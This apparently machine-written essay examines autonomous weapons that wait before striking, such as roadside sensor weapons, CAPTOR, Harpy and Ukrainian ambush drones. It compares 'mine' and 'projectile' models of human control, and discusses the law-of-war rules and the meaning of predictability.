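# Human control over autonomous weapons that wait before they strike

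## Weapons that are activated now and strike later

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. Some strike within seconds, such as a warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Others wait for hours, days or months until something matches their target description, so the person who activates one does not know which object or person it will hit, or when. Philosophers, lawyers, soldiers and diplomats disagree about whether anyone controls such a weapon and what the law of war requires of its users.

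Suppose an army engineer places an anti-vehicle weapon beside a road at the edge of a valley. It has a microphone and a ground-vibration sensor, and it fires at any vehicle whose noise and vibration match a tank's. She sets it to shut down after thirty days, activates it and withdraws with her unit. She has no radio link to it.

At that moment she knows where the weapon stands, how far it can shoot, what sets it off and when it will expire. Her scouts have told her that enemy tanks will probably use the road and that the farmers have left the valley. On the nineteenth day the weapon fires. She does not know that it has fired, or at what. The vehicle may have been a tank or a combine harvester, because the farmers came back in the second week to bring in the crop. This case is invented, but *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) notes that some anti-tank systems search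 for particular acoustic or seismic signatures and can hit heavy farm or construction machinery by mistake.

A weapon that is activated now and strikes later can hit the wrong target even though no part of it has failed. If an engineer leaves one beside a road in a valley, it works as its designers intended whether a tank or a harvester comes along. Whether the strike is a mistake depends on what happens in the valley after the engineer leaves. Some writers think of such a weapon as a mine that its victim sets off, others as a projectile that carries out a decision its user has already made.

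### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most definitions describe an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage (apply force to) targets without further human input. The Pentagon's version covers any weapon that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the drafters dropped the word "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator". The Pentagon's definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override.

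The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses nearly the same words in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defining these as weapons that can "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The ICRC adds that, because sensor readings trigger the strike, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. The American text does not state this consequence. Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser, says more bluntly in the organisation's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user.

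The formula covers many weapons. Wood lists the close-in guns that most navies use against missiles, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radio or radar emissions), certain anti-armour weapons and many loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find something to attack. The formula would also cover the robots of the *Terminator* films. The ICRC adds mines, which it calls unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and excludes machines that only steer themselves, missiles that lock on to a target a person has already picked, and software that helps people choose targets. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026).

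A mine fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets the Pentagon's policy, does not apply to mines. If Pentagon lawyers classed the roadside weapon as a mine, the directive's requirements on design and approval would not apply to it. The American definition may also change soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update, a period that ended in early September.

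Not everyone accepts such a broad definition. *Target profiles* (2019), which Richard Moyes wrote for the British weapons-scrutiny organisation Article 36, describes the dispute. Some states want to discuss only very complex future systems. Germany proposed covering only machines that can reason about a changing situation without pre-defined goals. Other states separate "automatic" weapons from "autonomous" ones because they consider automatic weapons more predictable. Moyes replies that old and new systems share the same process (sensors produce data, a machine analyses the data, the weapon applies force) and that the hazards come from that process. Wood instead complains that critics use too broad a definition and describe the weapons inaccurately.

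The broad definition identifies what the roadside weapon and the naval gun have in common, but it gives no reason to worry about one more than the other. Any such reason has to come from what triggers each weapon and how long it waits.

### Target profiles

A target profile is the set of sensor readings that makes the weapon strike. Moyes explains the idea by contrasting autonomous weapons with ordinary ones. A gunner applies force to a "where and when", choosing a place and a moment because he believes his target will be there. With an autonomous weapon, the user applies force to a "what". She chooses a type of thing, within some area and period, and the sensor readings then determine where and when the weapon strikes.

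Many landmines respond to weight, certain torpedoes to sound, some anti-armour munitions to the shape of a heat source, and some counter-missile systems to a radar signature. In Moyes's illustration, an anti-personnel mine goes off under a pressure greater than 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine under one greater than 150 kg. A person walking over the anti-vehicle mine would not set it off, but a bus would, because the pressure plate registers only weight.

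A profile therefore only approximates what the user wants to hit. It may include civilian objects and miss intended targets. Designers can tighten it to spare the harvester, but they then risk missing some tanks, and loosening it to catch every tank puts more farmers in danger. A profile that is good enough for ten minutes on an empty road may be a bad one for thirty days because, as Moyes observes, an unintended result becomes increasingly likely with more time and more encounters with diverse objects.

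How well the user understands what will trigger the weapon depends partly on the people who test it. Moyes imagines a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine, but testers try it only on armoured vehicles. They then tell the commander that it attacks armoured vehicles. Even if every test result is accurate, the commander may wrongly believe that it attacks nothing else, because nobody tested it on other vehicles. Machine learning makes the problem harder because engineers may be unable to say which features trigger recognition, and an object that sets the weapon off by mistake may look nothing like a tank to a person.

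### Why waiting is separate from sophistication

Dwell time is the time between a weapon's activation and its strike, expiry or recall. In the valley it was nineteen days, and it would have been thirty if nothing had matched the profile. A long-dwell weapon is an autonomous weapon whose dwell time is long enough for its surroundings to change after the last human decision. How long that takes depends on the place, so the definition sets no fixed number of hours. It may take less than an hour at a crossroads that refugees are about to reach, and more than a month inside a fenced area that nobody enters.

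Dwell time has little to do with how sophisticated a weapon is. A mine with a spring under a plate can wait for years, while a close-in naval gun that needs radar and a computer to track a missile fires within seconds. Some weapons combine advanced sensors with a long wait, such as the encapsulated torpedo mine, a sea mine that releases a torpedo. The official definitions do not depend on sophistication either. The US Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon's categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and the ICRC accepts that an autonomous weapon may be technically simple.

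The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) found two ideas in the literature that can be confused: how specifically people designate the target, by place, time and description, and how many different things the weapon can do on its own. A landmine can only explode, so people tend not to think of it as autonomous. But its user has specified almost nothing about when it will strike, and may know less about the eventual victim than a sailor knows about the missile that his ship's computer is tracking.

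Better technology would close part of the gap. A finer sensor could distinguish the harvester's engine from the tank's, so the engineer would have less to fear from the farmers' return. But she still would not learn from it that the two armies had signed a truce on the tenth day, or that a family was sheltering beside the disabled tank that a second tank had come to tow.

Enthusiasts for advanced weapons propose giving the machine a second profile of things that should stop it from firing, such as a medical emblem. Moyes doubts that this helps as much as it seems to, because the profile protects only what designers thought to include and sensors can detect. The law also presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of protected signatures pushes civilians to identify themselves. His objection is strongest for people, who carry no reliable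 civilian marking, and weaker for a few large, well-marked objects. Even for those, he warns that an enemy who learned of the mechanism might misuse the emblem.

Current military practice avoids much of the difficulty. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons operate where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out, many are fixed in place, and operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. By contrast, nobody is watching the roadside weapon, and the road is still open to civilians.

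### Three rules of the law of war

Three rules on attacks in the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, bear directly on the valley. They appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

The principle of distinction limits whom and what the warring parties may attack. Under Article 48, they must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at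 the time".

A tank is a military objective by its nature, while a harvester may become one by its use if enemy troops drag guns out of the mud with it. A microphone would pick up much the same sound from the harvester whether or not troops were using it. The ICRC singles out such objects as a difficulty because their status depends on contextual cues that a general target profile captures badly.

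Proportionality limits civilian harm from attacks on proper targets. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the attacker may expect incidental civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Wood stresses that the rule can allow an attack even when the attacker knows it will harm civilians. The engineer has to weigh the harm against the advantage nineteen days early, without knowing how many people will be near the vehicle or how much military advantage destroying it will bring by then.

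Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions, including constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. The engineer could send scouts, pick a road that farmers do not use, or set the weapon to expire after three days. Once she leaves, she cannot verify anything more because she has no link to the weapon.

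All of these duties fall on people, not on the weapon. The ICRC concludes from this that users must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Wood reads the law as less demanding. In his view, users do not break the law merely because a weapon might hit a civilian machine. Whether they do depends on the risk, the alternatives and the military advantage in the particular case.

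### "Meaningful human control" and the talks in Geneva

Much of the debate uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which is newer than most of the weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the group Article 36 with coining it. The group, named after the article of Additional Protocol I on the legal review of new weapons, set out the phrase in an April 2013 commentary on British policy, which asked for such control over individual attacks. Others soon dropped the reference to individual attacks, and some now speak of control over weapon systems, or over the functions of selecting and attacking targets. The engineer's case shows why it matters what is being controlled. She placed the weapon and chose its settings, so in one sense she controlled it, but on the nineteenth day she could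 do nothing about the attack itself. The phrase's vagueness helped it spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), credit it with a "constructive ambiguity" that appealed to governments with opposed positions, but complain that nobody has settled what it requires. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause unnecessary suffering. Its members add a protocol for each kind of weapon, as they did for blinding lasers. They agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons. Experts began meeting in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts later took over. In 2019 the member states reaffirmed that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but they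 still differ over what that law requires. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security reported in July 2026 that states had not achieved it, partly because they could not agree on a definition.

The strike in the valley raises three questions for the engineer and her commanders. Can she control a weapon whose target she will never see through what she knows and decides before she leaves? Is it lawful to leave the weapon there if she can say what types of vehicle it will hit but not which one? If it hits a harvester and kills the farmer driving it, who is accountable for his death?

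## The mine model and the projectile model

On the projectile model of the strike in the valley, the engineer attacked the vehicle, slowly and from a distance, while on the mine model she left something dangerous beside a road and the vehicle ran into it.

On the projectile model, the weapon carries out an attack its user has already decided on, as a shell or a guided missile does. Its premises are:

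- The user selects the target, by fixing what the weapon will respond to, where, and for how long.
- The attack starts when she activates the weapon, and everything afterwards is part of carrying it out.
- Her last decision was a decision to strike.
- The danger ends when the weapon has run its course, by hitting something or by expiring.

On the mine model, the weapon is a standing hazard, and whoever or whatever meets its target profile sets it off:

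- Nobody selects the individual target. The user picks a type of thing, and the movements of people and vehicles settle which one the weapon hits.
- The violence happens when a victim arrives, which may be never.
- The user's last decision was to leave a hazard in a place.
- The danger lasts until a strike uses up the weapon, a timer disarms it or somebody removes it.

Applied to the roadside weapon, the two models give these answers:

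| Question | Projectile model | Mine model |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected the vehicle? | The engineer, when she set the profile, the place and the thirty days | Nobody; the driver set the weapon off by driving past |
| When did the attack happen? | It began at activation and ended with the strike | On the nineteenth day |
| What was her last decision about? | Destroying tanks that use this road | Leaving a weapon beside the road |
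| What could have ended the danger without a strike? | The weapon reaching its thirty-day limit, as a missile runs out of fuel | The timer, or an engineer coming back to disarm it |

The models agree about every physical event in the valley. They differ over how much the engineer's decision covered. On the projectile model, hitting the harvester was a badly aimed attack. On the mine model, it was the sort of accident to expect when someone leaves a hazard where farmers work. (When an "attack" begins in the legal sense is a separate dispute.)

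### Wood's argument that the weapon executes a process

Wood, who works on the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, defends the projectile model with a definition. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and an act needs an actor. A weapon cannot choose anything, so it is not an actor and cannot attack in either the legal or the philosophical sense. Wood writes that autonomous weapons "execute processes" on behalf of the people who deploy them. Everything after deployment is such a process, much as a guided missile follows its program or an artillery shell follows the path set by its firing position. Even when a shell drifts in a way that nobody foresaw, nobody concludes that it decided where to land.

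Wood applies the same reasoning to weapons that use machine learning. Their processes may be probabilistic, so the same settings can produce a range of results, but this variation does not mean that the weapon makes a choice. Users can also narrow the range through the weapon's design, its engagement settings and the ammunition they load. Wood therefore thinks commanders should ask whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission, rather than whether it is predictable in general.

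His main example is an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians usually work among the soldiers. The attacker has a guided bomb and a small armed drone that recognises combat dress and, less reliably, weapons. The bomb would kill everyone inside, while the drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians. Those civilians would die because the drone's software sometimes classifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol.

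Someone might object that the drone picks out civilians and shoots them, whereas the bomb kills them only because they are near a military target. Wood asks who, in that case, has broken the rule on distinction. The drone can't have, because it is not an agent. The attacker directed both weapons at the same command centre, knowing that civilians inside would probably die, and the bomb cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers at all.

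This is attractive because commanders cannot blame the machine. It also avoids projecting human behaviour onto machines. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of experts and government officials, includes a speaker's warning against doing so. The speaker preferred to ask which parts of the targeting process people had handed over.

But the premise that a weapon is not an agent is as compatible with the mine model as with the projectile model, because a mine is not an agent either. A mine under a path also carries out a process that somebody started, and the mine model does not require the mine to make decisions. Wood's comparison with a shell therefore depends on the process resembling a shell's flight in the respects that matter, and this resemblance weakens over a long wait.

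A gunner chooses a point, and the shell arrives so soon that little can have changed there. Firing settles the time and place of impact, apart from some error, and drift is a departure from the point he chose. The engineer in the valley chose no particular vehicle, so hitting the harvester was not drift. The weapon did exactly what she had set it to do, and greater accuracy would not have helped the farmer.

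The command centre example does not fill this gap, because the attacker there has chosen one building, knows roughly who works in it and sends the drone in immediately. The example may well answer the worry about a machine picking out individuals inside a chosen building, but it is much less relevant to a weapon that waits thirty days on an open road.

Two hypothetical weapons separate the length of the wait from the choice of target. The first is a shell that takes thirty days to come down on a particular bridge. The gunner knows what it will hit but cannot know who will be crossing when it lands. The second is a gun that fires at the first vehicle it detects in the five seconds after he switches it on. He can see that the road is clear of farmers, but he may not know which of several approaching tanks the gun will hit. The roadside weapon combines the shell's long wait with the gun's unchosen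 target, so the comparison with an ordinary shell fails on both counts.

Wood could reply that fixing the place, the period and the profile is choosing a target in the only sense the law requires, and that an engineer who fixes them carelessly has attacked carelessly. He accepts that a weapon without limits of time and place could present grave risks to large areas. But this concession is only about risk. On his premises, an unlimited weapon would still be executing its user's process, and so would a forgotten mine that kills a farmer decades after the war. If the description fits that mine as well as it fits a shell, we cannot use it to determine how far a user's decision reaches. Wood says in a footnote that the full argument was too long for his article and that he and his co-authors have further work in progress, so a better defence of the comparison may follow.

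### What the mine model explains, and where it misleads

In the valley, whether the weapon hit a tank or a harvester depended on which of them came down the road, and the engineer had no influence over that. The mine model emphasises this fact and the wait before the strike. Someone who thinks of the weapon as a hazard she has left behind has reason to ask the questions that mine treaties deal with, such as who might wander into it, whether her unit has mapped it and who will clear it. If she thinks of it as a shell in the air instead, she may feel that there is nothing left to do.

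The mine model also explains why armies want weapons that wait. A shell that hits nothing has usually failed, but a minefield can work without any mine exploding if the enemy halts or takes another road. In *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024), the German researcher Frank Sauer describes the vast Russian minefields that Ukrainian forces met in the Zaporizhzhia and Donetsk regions during their 2023 counter-offensive. Anti-tank mines were crucial in slowing and finally thwarting the offensive. The Baltic states, Finland and Poland now plan defensive lines of their own. Much of the value of weapons used this way lies in the threat they pose, which lasts only as long as they stay active.

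The mine model accounts less well for the user's own choices. The harvester's driver set off the weapon, but he was only driving home with the crop. The engineer had picked a road where her scouts expected tanks and activated a weapon that responds to the sound of tanks. An account that begins with the driver's arrival can make her look like a bystander. This is perhaps a fault more in how people may use the model than in its premises, since leaving a hazard is also an action.

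A more serious problem with the mine comparison is that loitering munitions move. An ordinary mine stays where somebody put it, so people can learn to keep away, but a loitering munition flies around looking for its target and can reach people who never went near the launch site. Calling it a mine may therefore understate the danger. The comparison also works badly when the user has a particular ship or submarine in mind and the weapon's sensors only do the last part of the aiming.

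### Whether a mine selects anything

Writers disagree about whether a mine is an autonomous weapon. Sauer says an anti-personnel mine with a tripwire is not one, because it has only two states, on and off, and selects nothing, so it cannot tell a soldier from a child. He says anti-tank mines that have sensors and a mechanism for selecting targets do have autonomy, "albeit crude". The ICRC, by contrast, now counts mines in general as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

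Whether a landmine counts as an autonomous weapon depends largely on what "select" means. In its 2016 definition, the ICRC explained the word as "search for or detect, identify, track, select". A tripwire detects something only in the sense that a leg pulls it, and it does not identify or track anything. The examples that accompanied the definition included sea mines that fire torpedoes, but no landmines.

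Sauer's distinction between mines that select targets and mines that don't is hard to apply to simpler mines. One mine that he credits with target selection, the German PARM, has a pressure-sensitive cable that a car can cross safely and a tank cannot. An anti-personnel mine that needs 10 kg of pressure also selects by weight, though nearly every human being is heavy enough to set it off. It seems more accurate to treat selection as a matter of degree, measured by the share of passing objects and people that don't trigger the weapon. A tripwire is close to zero on that measure. Its user has chosen a place and a period of time, with almost no description of a target, and Sauer is right that this differs from setting a weapon to respond to the sound of a tank. But the difference doesn't help the person who meets the tripwire. If anything, a weapon that selects less fits the mine model better.

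American policy does not address the question. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excluded mines, and the January 2023 version kept that exclusion, along with one for unguided munitions. The directive therefore covers neither plain mines nor plain shells, the two weapons that give the models their names, but it regulates a range of weapons in between. Its scope determines which office has to approve what, but hardly clarifies what a mine is.

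### Homing torpedoes and a missile that searches

American forces first used the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo in combat in May 1943. An aircraft dropped it into the sea, where hydrophones (underwater microphones) around its middle picked up the noise of a German U-boat, and the torpedo steered towards the noise. Fido fits the projectile model well because the aircrew chose the target. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, classes Fido among munitions that home in on targets people have selected.

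Even so, the torpedo homed in on a noise. If two submarines had been close together, it might have gone for the wrong one. The crew hit the submarine they had chosen mostly because the attack took little time and covered a small stretch of water.

Whether people can control a weapon after launch can depend on how they use it. According to the ICRC, the MK 48, a later torpedo, can follow commands sent along a wire or rely on its own sensors after launch. The same torpedo may therefore remain under someone's control throughout its run or be out of reach from the start.

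The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon of the early 1980s that never saw combat, could also search for its target. As CNAS describes it, a crew fired the missile along a path towards an enemy ship whose direction they knew and whose distance they had estimated. If the missile had detected nothing by the end of that path, it began a radar search of the area the ship could have reached since launch.

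The area of that search grows quickly with time. Suppose the ship can make 30 knots and may have turned in any direction. After half an hour it could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its old position, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour the radius is 30 miles and the circle covers about 2,800. Doubling the time quadruples the area and, if shipping is evenly spread, the number of other ships that the radar may find first. The longer the missile takes, the less sure the crew can be that it will hit the particular ship they intended.

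### CAPTOR

CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was an American sea mine that entered service in 1979 and is no longer in use. CNAS describes how it worked. After its crew activated it, the mine sat anchored to the floor of deep water. Its upward-looking sonar ignored surface ships and responded only to submarines. When the sonar detected a hostile submarine, the mine released a torpedo that homed in on it. Nobody had to supervise or approve any of these steps.

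Once released, CAPTOR's torpedo did what Fido did. But an aircrew decided to drop Fido on a submarine that they believed was there, whereas no person would have decided to release CAPTOR's torpedo at the submarine it went after. The people who laid the mine might have been home for months. The projectile model therefore describes the last few minutes correctly, except that no person fires the projectile. The mine model describes the months before the release but is of little use for describing the chase.

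CAPTOR also shows that a mine-like weapon need not endanger civilians. CNAS rates the risk of an unintended strike as extremely low, since there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarine crews would know where the minefields were and avoid them. These reasons have more to do with the deep sea than with the weapon itself. The ICRC's list also includes the PMK-2, a Chinese and Russian mine that fires its torpedo when it detects a target ship. In waters with merchant traffic, the risk of an unintended strike would depend much more on how well its sensors distinguished one ship from another.

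Such a weapon fits awkwardly under the American directive. The directive covers guided munitions capable of automated target selection, which seems to describe the torpedo, but it excludes mines, and the whole device is usually called a mine. CNAS still classifies CAPTOR as an autonomous weapon, of a type it calls "static search", which stays in place while searching for a target.

### Harpy

A crew launches Harpy from the ground, and it navigates by itself to an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there for "many hours", according to its maker's publicity. When a radar starts to emit and the signal matches one of Harpy's stored signatures, Harpy attacks the radar. According to Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, the last human decision is to launch the missile, and no person makes a targeting judgment.

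On that description, Harpy has features of both models. It flies like a missile, and a crew launches it for a definite military purpose. But the radar's operators trigger it by turning their radar on, and they can protect themselves by leaving it off. That may suit the attacker nearly as well as destroying the radar, because a radar that is off cannot guide anything at his aircraft. The maker describes sending several Harpies to "suppress and destroy" radars over a wide area, and the suppression works through threat, as a minefield does. Civilian radars are also at risk, and Wood accepts that anti-radiation missiles may home in on them.

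It is unclear how much of this the weapon in service did on its own. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in June 2015 that a person is always involved when the system acquires a target and that current systems have no loitering mode. Saxon contrasts this with the company's promotional material, which describes Harpy as detecting, engaging and destroying radars autonomously. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but they may partly differ because they describe different versions or modes. According to the ICRC, a related weapon, the Harop, can attack either autonomously or by remote control. If what the company told Saxon is accurate, the Harpy in service was closer to a remotely piloted drone than much of the debate assumes.

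### Drones that wait beside roads in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine now land small explosive drones beside roads and leave them there until a target passes. Ukrainians call them *zhduny*, roughly "the ones who wait". In *"Міни, що літають", змінюють правила війни в Україні* ("'Flying mines' are changing the rules of war in Ukraine"), the news agency UNIAN, relaying a Forbes article, calls them a cross between a mine and a kamikaze drone. In the cases where reporters describe the controls, a pilot still orders the strike, even though the drones look like the newest form of the mine model.

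A Ukrainian drone commander with the call sign "Michael" explained the procedure in that article. His crew first decides what to hunt, which may be supply traffic, foot patrols or armoured columns. Radio intercepts and reconnaissance drones show them when and where the enemy moves. The pilot then lands the drone in a hiding place, taking care not to snag its cable, and it may sit there for hours or all night. When the target comes and the drone takes off, the people below have a few seconds to react. An operator has to watch the screen throughout the wait, and the resulting fatigue is one of the main problems. UNIAN mentions artificial intelligence as a possible remedy. Michael says that a fully autonomous version is technically possible but would cross a critical line, because people would no longer choose the target.

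The cable is a glass fibre thinner than fishing line that runs back to the operator. It provides clear video at ranges of over 30 km and leaves no radio signal for the enemy to jam, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Radio control tends to fail when a drone lands, because the ground blocks the signal. The cable avoids this problem, which made long ambushes practical and keeps a pilot in charge of them.

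The practice is common. One Ukrainian brigade's drone battalion says such drones have waited on highways and in fields practically round the clock since the start of 2026, the Ukrainian outlet Channel 24 reports in *РЭБ больше не спасает* ("Jamming no longer helps"). In Channel 24's *Украина нашла новое применение для дронов на оптоволокне* ("Ukraine has found a new use for fibre-optic drones"), a Ukrainian analyst says that some pilots fake a breakdown and strike when an enemy soldier walks up to the drone. This must look like a booby trap to the soldier, but someone is watching him through the drone's camera.

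RBC-Ukraine's *Транспорт ловлять на слух. РФ застосовує нову тактику з дронами на фронті* ("They catch vehicles by ear: Russia uses a new drone tactic at the front", August 2026) describes Russian drones that hide out of drivers' sight and detect passing vehicles by their sound. The description fits both a drone that alerts its pilot and one that launches itself, but only the second would be an autonomous weapon.

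The cable can also fail. The Polish outlet Forsal describes unverified footage from a Russian drone waiting on the ground for a vehicle. A strange craft approaches and shines a beam on the fibre, and the operator begins to lose contact (*Rosjanie nagrali tajemniczy dron Ukrainy*, "The Russians filmed a mysterious Ukrainian drone"). If cutting cables becomes routine, armies will have a strong reason to build drones that can finish the ambush without an operator.

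For now, these drones differ from the roadside weapon because they wait before the last human decision rather than after it. The pilot may land the drone without knowing what will come down the road, but he sees the truck before he attacks it. In the valley, the engineer does not know what changes while the weapon waits.

### Four scales instead of two boxes

People seem to choose between the two models mainly on the basis of four features: how long the weapon runs after the last human decision, how large an area it can reach, whether anyone can call it back, and whether the user has a particular target in mind. The weapons above differ on these features.

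| Weapon | Time from last human decision to strike | Area within reach | Recall | Particular target in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | Very short | Around one chosen point | No | Yes |
| Fido torpedo | Short | Water near the drop point | No | Yes, one submarine |
| CAPTOR | Open-ended | Around a fixed mooring | No | No |
| Harpy, if it loiters as advertised | Up to many hours | Wide | Disputed | No |
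| Waiting drone on a cable | Seconds | Around its hiding place | Yes, while the cable holds | Yes, on camera |
| Roadside weapon | Up to thirty days | One stretch of road | No | No |

The columns don't vary together, as they would if the models named two natural kinds of weapon. Recall is the oddest column. People often treat the ability to intervene as the mark of control, and by that measure a modern minefield is under more control than an artillery shell. Nobody can call back a shell, but Sauer reports that the anti-vehicle mines planned for NATO's eastern border are networked and that soldiers will be able to switch them off remotely, for instance to let their own side cross.

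The delay before a strike and the choice of target can also vary independently. The CBU-105, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, is a guided canister that an aircraft drops over a group of vehicles. It releases 40 small munitions, each of which uses its own sensors to select and attack an armoured vehicle. A person chooses the group but not the individual vehicles, and the strike follows almost at once. CNAS explains that the Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous because a person selected the group beforehand. Whether tanks count as a selected group or just as whatever happens to be in the area depends on how tightly packed they are, which is again a question of degree.

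The case of LOCAAS, a small American loitering munition for finding mobile missile launchers, suggests that officials have thought this way in practice. It could fly out about 70 miles and then search a 62-square-mile area for anything that matched its library of signatures. According to CNAS, the tests succeeded, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lengthened. A data link would have dealt with the problem by letting an operator step in, but it would have cost more and given the enemy a new weakness to exploit. How much the target-recognition software worried officials depended on how far and how long it would run, and a greater ability to recall the weapon could have made up for a longer mission or a larger search area.

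The four scales measure how much the user's last decision settled about the eventual strike, not how many civilians are nearby. This is why CAPTOR can look so much like a mine in the table and still have posed little danger to civilians. The roadside weapon is close to the mine end on time, recall and knowledge of a particular target, and resembles a shell only in its short reach. The engineer could shorten the wait with a three-day timer and add a radio link to switch the weapon off, but she would still not know which vehicle was coming down the road.

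## What it means for a target to be predictable

The engineer may still know from tests that her weapon fires at nearly every tank and at very few tractors, and that its battery lasts a month in the cold. She may also know that a burning vehicle would block the only road to the hospital. People call a weapon "predictable" based on any of these kinds of knowledge, so some of their disagreements are only about what the word means.

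### Four senses of the word

- Reliability is how consistently the weapon works as built. A flat battery or a dud warhead makes it unreliable.
- Kind-level predictability is knowing what sorts of things the weapon will strike, and how often it will err.
- Case-level predictability is knowing which particular object or person it will strike, where and when.
- Predictability of the wider effects is knowing what follows from the strike, such as who is standing nearby, whether the farmers give up the harvest, or whether the enemy retaliates.

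The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes two senses of predictability. Broadly, it means knowing the outcome of activating the weapon in a particular circumstance, including the effects, and narrowly, it means knowing how the weapon carries out its task. The paper treats reliability separately, as a measure of how often the weapon fails.

The ICRC's broad sense of predictability combines case-level predictability with predictability of the wider effects. Its example is a loitering weapon like Harpy, whose user doesn't know which radar it will attack or whether civilians will be nearby. Kind-level predictability doesn't exactly fit either of the ICRC's senses. The engineer could understand how the weapon works at every step, from microphone to warhead, and still not know how often it will make mistakes on this road, because that also depends on which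 vehicles people drive there.

UNIDIR defined predictability in a 2017 primer for the Geneva talks as the ability to know that a system will very probably act in a particular way at a particular time. It treated reliability as consistent performance, in line with past experience. A machine can therefore be both predictable and unreliable. UNIDIR gives the example of a laptop that fails to start after its owner has left it in the sun, a failure she can predict if she has learned that heat drains the battery.

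UNIDIR describes the landmine as a device whose behaviour people can know in advance from its simple mechanics. The ICRC, however, calls anti-personnel mines "highly unpredictable" in the broad sense, since nobody knows who will tread on one, or when. These descriptions do not conflict, because UNIDIR is referring to the kind of event that sets off a mine, while the ICRC is referring to the particular victim.

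### A mine, a missile and a drone with trained software

An anti-personnel mine in good condition is reliable, and the kind of target it will strike is about as predictable as it can be for any weapon. This is not reassuring, because that kind includes children. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, note more generally that what a system will do includes its incorrect outcomes as well as its correct ones.

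A crew might aim an old missile at the coordinates of a bridge even though one in five warheads from its batch is a dud. The missile is unreliable, but the crew knows exactly which object the missile will hit, even if the crew does not know who will be crossing the bridge at the time.

Suppose a drone's motors and warhead never fail, and it identifies targets with an image classifier, software that its developers have trained on thousands of labelled pictures. Nobody knows how often the classifier will mistake a removal van for a military truck. If the crew releases the drone at a single truck on an empty plain, they know which object it will strike, if it strikes at all. If they release it over a town, they don't know which object it will strike or how often the classifier makes mistakes.

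| Weapon | Works as built? | Kind of target and error rate known? | Particular target known? | Wider effects known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes, anyone heavy enough | No | Poorly |
| Old missile aimed at a bridge | Four times in five | Yes, whatever stands at that point | Yes | Partly |
| Drone with a classifier, released at a lone truck | Yes | No | Yes | Fairly well, on an empty plain |

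The roadside weapon is the reverse of the drone over the plain. If its testers have tested it properly, the engineer knows what kind of target it will strike and perhaps its error rate, but not which vehicle it will strike.

### Wallach's proposal

Reliability was an adequate standard while weapons were mechanically simple. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wendell Wallach (2016) told the states meeting in Geneva that it no longer suffices for computers and robots that act with increasing independence and may learn. Wallach, an American technology ethicist who favours a ban, proposed judging such weapons by their predictability. He argued that only a law of physics is absolutely predictable, so predictability is a matter of degree, and one could in theory express it as a probability. A weapon is predictable to the extent that it behaves as people anticipate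 and produces the intended result, within the limits of the task its designers had in mind.

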